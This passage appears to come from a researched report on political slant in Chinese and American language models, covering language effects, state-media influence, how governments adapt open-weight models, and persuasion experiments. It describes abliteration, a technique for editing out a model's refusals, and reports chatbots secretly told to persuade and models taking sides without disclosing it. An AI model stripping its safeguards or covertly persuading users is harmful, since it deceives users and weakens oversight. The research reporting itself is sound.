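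American and European politics appear more clearly in how models judge people. Teuken, a German model, is the clearest case of a builder deliberately adding values, because its developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Buyl and colleagues found that its French and Spanish answers stood out at the progressive, pluralist end of the range. A government that objects to imported values has the same reason to examine Teuken as it has to examine Qwen.

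A slanted model can get facts wrong, for example by denying that the Chinese army fired on civilians in 1989, or it can make judgments that many people share and others reject, for example by writing warmly about environmental campaigners. CAISI and *InfoOps Bench* mostly measure the first kind of slant, and Buyl and colleagues the second. Chinese models do worse on the first, but there is no neutral position from which to measure the second, as Buyl and colleagues themselves point out. They also warned in 2024, the year before the American order on "woke" AI, that laws enforcing neutrality would be open to political abuse.

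Lim and Röttger, in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested American and Chinese models on the same 60 issues, drawn from both countries' media. The builder's country and the language of the question both affected the answers. Language had the stronger effect overall, especially on China-related issues such as sovereignty.

The language of a prompt can even lead an American model to take China's position. Ko asked Bolt, a 2026 model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of a "yes" was 3 percent in English, 6 percent in Traditional Chinese characters, and 91 percent when the same Chinese sentence was written in Simplified characters. NVIDIA says it tested for bias only in English. It also lists post-training data it generated with Chinese companies' models, though nobody has shown that these data caused the result.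 The builder's nationality is a poor guide to where a system's components or training data came from, as with São Paulo's cameras, which combine Chinese hardware with American chips.

State media also influence American models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) compared models' answers in the languages of 37 countries (Giglietto, *State media control influences large language models*). The less media freedom a country had, the more favourable models were to its government when asked in its language. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* gives Turkmenistan and Vietnam as examples. Because this comparison shows only a correlation, the researchers also studied China in detail. They found that training datasets contained text scripted by the Chinese state, and that exposing a model to such text made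 its answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

The finding complicates the idea that imported models carry their builders' values. A Vietnamese official who asks an American model about Vietnam's government, in Vietnamese, may get an answer that reflects Vietnam's own state press rather than American or Chinese politics. The user can't easily tell where the answer came from, because these models "separate the message from the messenger", as the political scientist Brandon Stewart told Princeton SPIA (2026).

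Some political tendencies seem to have little to do with the nationality of a model's builder. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises and recorded how aggressive their responses were. DeepSeek and Qwen2, both Chinese, were more hawkish than the American GPT-4o, but so were two other American models, Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama.

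### From test questions to real use

Buyl and colleagues asked models for ordinary descriptions because few people ask a chatbot to say yes or no to a statement about sovereignty. Earlier research had also found that models answer political questionnaires inconsistently, and that even the order of the options can change the result. A farmer who asks a ministry's chatbot about fertiliser may never encounter any slant in its answers about Taiwan. But a test limited to Taiwan and Tiananmen will miss slants that matter more locally, such as in how a model describes a Chinese-owned mine or a disputed reef in the South China Sea.

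The wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer. In Simplified characters, the probability that Bolt would agree that Taiwan belonged to the People's Republic fell from 91 to 23 percent when Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". Colville and colleagues found a similar effect in a Japanese model based on Qwen. When asked about the Senkaku Islands, it acknowledged that Japan controls them, but when the question also gave their Chinese name, Diaoyu, it called them Chinese territory since ancient times.

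Poor question sets can also make a model look slanted when it isn't. Naseh and colleagues looked at a public collection of 1,156 questions meant to detect Chinese censorship and found that one of OpenAI's models also refused about 83 percent of them. Many of the questions were requests for something harmful that happened to involve China.

These problems distort a model's absolute score more than they distort comparisons in which the wording stays the same. When Ko changed the name, every model's score rose, but the gap between the two scripts hardly moved, going from 0.53 to 0.49 for Bolt on a scale from −1 to 1. Statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed almost no gap, so the models were not simply worse at reading Simplified characters. A finding that the same model answers differently in two languages is much firmer than a finding that a model is "26 percent aligned" with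 a government, because that number depends heavily on who wrote the questions.

### A ministry adapts a downloaded model

Suppose an education ministry in Southeast Asia wants a model to help teachers write history lessons in the national language. It picks a version of Qwen, which is free. After each change to the model, officials ask it three questions: whether Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China, what happened in Beijing in June 1989, and what their own country's late dictator did. Nobody has followed a single real model through all these changes, but separate studies have tested most of them.

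Downloading the model removes the provider's filter, but the answers may not improve. Naseh and colleagues ran R1 on their own machines and still got its stock replies. Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking kept closer to the official line than the version on its website. The website version could search the internet, and it used sources such as Human Rights Watch until the filter activated. If the ministry doesn't add its own search tool, its teachers will get only what the model learned in training.

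**Asking in the national language** may help with the first two questions. In CAISI's test, Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. But the pattern isn't dependable. Colville and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 about China's international reputation, and it listed criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi. Its successor, Qwen3, defended China's conduct in Xinjiang when asked in English and cited human rights groups when asked in Thai and Hindi. The ministry therefore can't rely on anyone's English results and has to run its own tests. Using the national language may make answers to the third question worse if most of the text about the dictator in that language comes from newspapers he controlled.

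**Removing the refusals.** Hobbyists have a technique for this called abliteration. They compare a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and edit the parameters so that the model can no longer move that way. Ko tested it on Bolt and on a 2026 version of Qwen. For each pair of opposing statements about Taiwan, Ko calculated:

score = probability of "yes" to Taiwan's position − probability of "yes" to Beijing's position

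Scores range from −1 for a model whose answers always favor Beijing to 1 for one whose answers always favor Taiwan. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, defines the positive end by Taiwan's constitution, so a high score means agreement with Taipei rather than neutrality.

| Average score on 16 pairs about Taiwan | Traditional characters | Simplified characters | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
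| Bolt, refusals removed | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusals removed | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen, refusals removed, with four sentences of instructions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The edit would most improve answers to the ministry's second question. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about 1989, and the edited one refused none, though it still used Beijing's phrase "political turmoil" in some answers. On the first question, the edited model still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of at least 77 percent in all three versions of the question. The edit stops the model from refusing but adds no new information or opinion to replace what it learned.

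Retraining can go further than this edit, because it can change what a model says as well as whether it answers. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer the questions it had avoided and named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. But Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek's model with the refusals removed still gave answers shaped by official guidance. A ministry that chose a retrained model would need to check what it says about 1989, not just whether it answers.

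One local change is to train an imported model further on local text, as Singapore's national AI programme does with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of Meta's Llama. According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the base model had learned from 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the adaptation added 100 billion in the region's languages, about 0.3 percent of the original amount. Late training can have more influence than its size suggests, but text about regional languages and customs is unlikely to change what a model has learned about Taiwan.

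A newer version of SEA-LION may take in more of Qwen's politics. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, updated in May 2026, says the developers trained it to imitate a larger Qwen model, a method called distillation. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that R1's censorship carried over to models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. AI Singapore tested the new version on translation, reasoning, toxic language and cultural knowledge, but lists no test of political slant. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes an official exercise that looked for cultural stereotypes in an earlier SEA-LION, which was based on a Google model. It is therefore unknown whether Alibaba's politics survive in SEA-LION, and testing it on the 16 pairs of statements that Ko used would be an easy way to start finding out.

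Tests of two other Asian models suggest that some of the base model's politics survive local changes. Colville and colleagues asked the Japanese company Abeja's model, which is built on Qwen2.5, about human rights in Xinjiang. In one reply it said that Alibaba had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users, is built on DeepSeek V3. It gave balanced information on some subjects in English, but seemed to revert to DeepSeek's answers when a sensitive question was in Chinese or contained a typing error. The evidence is thin, with three attempts at each question, and a Swedish agency that works against foreign influence paid for the research. Still, a ministry's own tests could easily miss a change in answers caused by a typing error.

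Adding local text to a model's training data also brings in local political views. Context reported that an early version of SEA-LION gave an answer about Suharto, Indonesia's former dictator, that focused on his achievements, while answers from Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his human rights record. This change could therefore worsen the answer to the ministry's third question, and the foreign builder would have played no part in that.

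Singapore has at least avoided depending on one supplier. SEA-LION also has versions built on Llama and Google's Gemma, as GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports. Changing the base model takes work, but far less than replacing a city's cameras and data centre.

**Writing instructions.** The easiest change in Ko's tests, adding a system prompt, had the largest effect. A system prompt is text that the model receives before every question. In four sentences, Ko told the edited Qwen that it was assisting a user in Taiwan, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, and that it could explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact. Scores rose above 0.9 in both scripts and in English, partly because the prompt contained the answers to the test. Answers about 1989 also moved away from Beijing's account, although the prompt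 didn't mention 1989.

Ko expects pro-Beijing instructions to work just as well. The education ministry could use the same method to make its model praise the late dictator in every history lesson, whichever country the model came from.

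## Whether users and governments take on the politics of an imported model

The slants that researchers measure in language models matter only if people use the models and change their opinions as a result. A slanted answer about Taiwan, for example, changes nothing in Kenya if nobody there asks about Taiwan. The models are reaching more people every year. Chatbots can change people's opinions considerably when they are instructed to persuade, but much less without that instruction, and imported models usually come without it.

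### Who uses which model

Most people in the three regions don't use these models yet. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 15.4 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 27.5 percent in the Global North. Parts of Southeast Asia are catching up. In less than a year, the share of users grew by 36 percent in Thailand, 31 percent in Laos and about 25 percent in Vietnam and Cambodia. The share grew at a similar rate in El Salvador.

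Estimates of which chatbots people use differ widely. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Republic World (2026) gives DeepSeek's market share as 11 to 14 percent in countries including Ethiopia, Uganda and Zimbabwe, and 49 percent in Cuba. But February 2026 figures from StatCounter, a firm that tracks web traffic, give ChatGPT 79 percent of the African market and DeepSeek 0.01 percent, according to Voronoi. StatCounter may miss people who use phone apps. Microsoft uses data from its own products, adjusted for the devices people own, and it competes with DeepSeek.

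Even if Microsoft is right, DeepSeek's direct audience in Africa is small. At the Global South's average rate of AI use, a 14 percent share would be about 2 percent of working-age people. Some of them never chose it, because its popularity in many places is linked to its being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026).

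Chinese models may reach more people through products that local companies build on them. In Uganda, a service called Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. It runs on Alibaba's Qwen, which its developers preferred to the Meta and Google models they tested, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). Nigerian developers have used Chinese models to make teaching tools for high school students, and Ghanaians are building local chatbots with them, according to a New York Times passage in Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa*. Kenyan companies use DeepSeek and Qwen for legal services, document processing and coding. The founder of one Kenyan start-up told China's state news agency that most clients choose the Chinese model, mainly because it is cheap and needs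 less computing power (Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026)).

Governments' own uses are harder to trace. Singapore's national programme offers a version of its SEA-LION model built on Qwen. The Chinese company iFLYTEK has signed agreements with partners in Laos, Malaysia and Thailand for a model that covers Southeast Asian languages. However, the Malaysian project described in Xinhua's *Chinese AI firms support local large language model development in emerging markets* (2026) is a dubbing and translation centre run with a broadcaster. Crop advice and dubbing seldom raise topics on which Beijing has a position. The teaching tools are more likely to do so, since a history lesson can hardly avoid politics.

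### What Washington and Beijing offer

The United States government says openly that it wants to export values along with AI. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of American companies to put together "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers. A package includes hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and sector-specific applications. The agency had received 78 applications to the program by July, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

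The U.S. Department of Commerce says American officials will offer the chosen packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The law firm Pillsbury says the companies may also get priority for export licences and referrals for federal financing. William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible, said in an International Trade Administration statement that the programme should help to build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values". The U.S. government requires the models it uses itself to be ideologically neutral.

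Chinese companies compete mainly by giving their models away or selling access cheaply. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek and Huawei have also promoted DeepSeek's chatbot in Africa through partnerships and telecom services. The Chinese state's role is most visible in infrastructure. Ninsiima (2026) describes in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* how the Digital Silk Road finances the networks that AI depends on, with help from companies and state policy banks.

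These offers partly reverse the pattern of dependence we would expect from the camera trade. An American package that joins chips, data and models resembles a safe city contract, in which each part makes the others harder to replace. A ministry that downloads Qwen to its own servers, by contrast, has no obligation to Alibaba and can delete the model at any time.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

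Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how far chatbots can change political opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They ran a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Conversations of three to five rounds changed preferences more than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

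In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people's agreement by almost 12 percentage points compared with a control group. Among some participants contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

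Changes in opinion can carry over into behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI had a sizeable effect on whether participants then signed a real petition.

The most important result for recipient governments is that a small open-weight model, with help choosing its replies, was as persuasive as a far larger one. Hackenburg and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a specially trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o working alone. A government that wants a persuasive chatbot could therefore start from a small free model, whoever built it. It would also need a program to choose the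 replies, and the one in this study relied on a commercial model. The chatbot would promote the government's own politics, so this is a capability effect.

### Slant that nobody ordered

Some experiments test a model's usual behaviour, without instructing it to change people's minds. These come closer to ordinary use, such as a Ugandan asking DeepSeek for help with homework, and their results are mixed.

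In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 American voters during the 2024 presidential campaign. Most had five exchanges with one of three American models about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. Nobody had told the models to persuade, but their answers favoured Biden. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The researchers could not tell which feature of the conversations caused the shift, and the models are now more than two years old.

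Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, measured where 43 models stood on American policy issues and then had voters discuss an issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue one side, voters' opinions moved by more than 10 points compared with ordinary conversations. Without that instruction, they detected no effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. This is stronger evidence than Potter and colleagues' result, which may reflect the models' unusually strong preference for Biden or the attention required by five exchanges about the candidates.

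Both experiments made people talk about politics, which they seldom do with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 American voters who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view.

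| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most users rarely or never saw the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, although the researchers added features to steer people towards economic subjects. Those who did see it changed their views little, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. The hidden arguments also led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

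These results suggest that a model's slant on Taiwan or Tiananmen, which comes up in even fewer conversations, has little effect on most users. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and many Kenyans may not have firm views on Taiwan either. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, which they deliberately kept restrained, while a builder could train a model to persuade. The participants also knew they were in a study.

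A slant might have more influence on someone who asks for advice. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues made six models choose a side on 220 disputed questions, then asked the same questions while posing as a user who already leaned one way. The models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46 percent of replies when the user disagreed with the model's choice, and in 16 percent when the user agreed. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a position.

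Pradhan and colleagues found that models' differences on public policy didn't follow the builder's nationality. China's Qwen, France's Ministral and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra mostly agreed with the user. Among the other American models, Grok argued for its own position, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer usually gave no verdict. An official who asks Qwen about their plan to restrict protests may therefore get support for it, which would strengthen the official's existing aims rather than promote Chinese policy. The study used only English questions and did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

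All the voters in these persuasion experiments came from the United States, Britain, Canada or Poland. Effects could be larger where people have few other sources of information, or smaller where they distrust foreign technology. Research on Chinese censorship mostly studies what models write rather than how it affects users' views. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, leaves its influence on users to future work. A direct test would give Kenyan or Indonesian volunteers the same app for several months, running on Qwen for some and an American model for others, then compare their opinions of China and of protest.

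Such a test should also vary whether people know who built the model. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about a common economic misconception, and it persuaded them less if they had first read that it was politically biased. Someone who opens DeepSeek's own app can similarly discount what it says because of its origin, but a farmer using Sunflower may not know that it involves a Chinese model.

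### Writing with a slanted assistant

A model can also influence people by helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Its suggestions changed both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The survey came after the writing task, so it can't show whether the change lasted. The slant was deliberate, and the subject was much less sensitive than those on which Chinese models follow the official line.

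Models do have leanings when they write without such settings. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models neutrally worded requests on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced text. DeepSeek supported the proposal in most of its attempts on 38 issues, and Grok did so on 50. The proposals came from different parts of the political spectrum, so this looks more like a tendency to agree than an ideology. A civil servant who wants a speech in favour of a new policing law would probably get one from either model.

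At least one study of this kind included participants from a developing country. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) had Indian participants write with AI suggestions. According to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), the suggestions led them to describe Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exotic terms. The model influenced people outside its home culture without anyone directing it to. But the influence was on style, and changing how people describe a festival is very different from changing what they want from their government.

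### How models differ from cameras

When a model describes a crowd, its words may contain a political judgment, such as calling the crowd a threat. This makes models more likely to transfer values than cameras, which only record the crowd, because the recipient can read and copy the builder's norms. The experiments suggest that such judgments rarely change minds in casual use, but values may transfer more readily through official drafting. For example, a ministry might ask a model for a regulation on demonstrations and receive a draft that requires organisers to get a police permit. If the ministry had no such rule in mind and keeps the wording, the norm came from the model. Researchers could trace the norm's origin through saved prompts and drafts, which is rarely possible with a training course or a sales visit.

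A camera also affects people through the government that operates it, while a citizen can open a chatbot without official approval. A foreign chatbot builder could therefore influence public opinion in a country whose rulers object, which a camera maker can hardly do. This difference also makes a transfer of values more likely with chatbots, though the values would reach citizens before the state. If StatCounter's figures are even roughly right, the values that reach Africans through chatbots are more often American than Chinese. However, citizens' opinions change a country's rules only where rulers have to listen to them, and a government with a filter like Myanmar's can block the chatbot.

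The third difference points the other way, because an AI model can be easier to replace than a camera network. Ecuador would have to replace all its equipment to modernise its network without the Chinese company that built it, while Sunflower's developers could compare three companies' models before choosing one. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist, told a Chinese state newspaper that open-weight models let African teams run systems locally, retrain them on their own data and depend less on outsiders (China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026)). If a country can replace a model in weeks and without a new loan, it is less likely to adopt the builder's norms through dependence alone.

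This advantage belongs mainly to those who run the model themselves, and Kenya has few of the specialised chips this requires. Those who rent a model over the internet leave control with the builder, who can change its politics overnight. In May 2025 Grok, an American company's model, started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recall. The change was too crude to escape notice, but a subtler one might have lasted longer.

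### Censorship that the recipient adds

A government can also add its own politics to a model it imports. In Ko's tests, four sentences of instructions were enough to do this. A ministry could tell its chatbot to describe the president's opponents as criminals, or to send anyone who asks about a strike to an official website. If the ministry started with a Chinese model, the chatbot would already sometimes refuse to help organise protests outside China, and the ministry would be responsible for any other refusals.

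The commercial pressure that Velez and colleagues found would be weaker here because users are less able to leave a chatbot that seems biased. A pupil can't leave the only history tutor the school provides, and a farmer may have only one service that works in the local language. Pupils would also meet political subjects far more often than ordinary users, because their lessons require it.

SEA-LION's early answer about Suharto is a mild example of local politics in an adapted model, but it is not evidence that an official ordered anything. The tests of Malaysia's NurAI and Japan's Abeja model covered Chinese positions, not censorship added by local governments, so they can't show whether either model contains such censorship.

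Researchers could detect a government's changes to a model more easily than changes to a camera system's settings. If a ministry uses an open-weight model, anyone can download the original and ask both versions the same questions. Suppose the original describes a massacre by the national army and the ministry's chatbot refuses to discuss it. That refusal was introduced after Alibaba or Meta released the model. It could still be a side effect of retraining, so researchers would need the ministry's instructions and training data to determine whether someone intended it.
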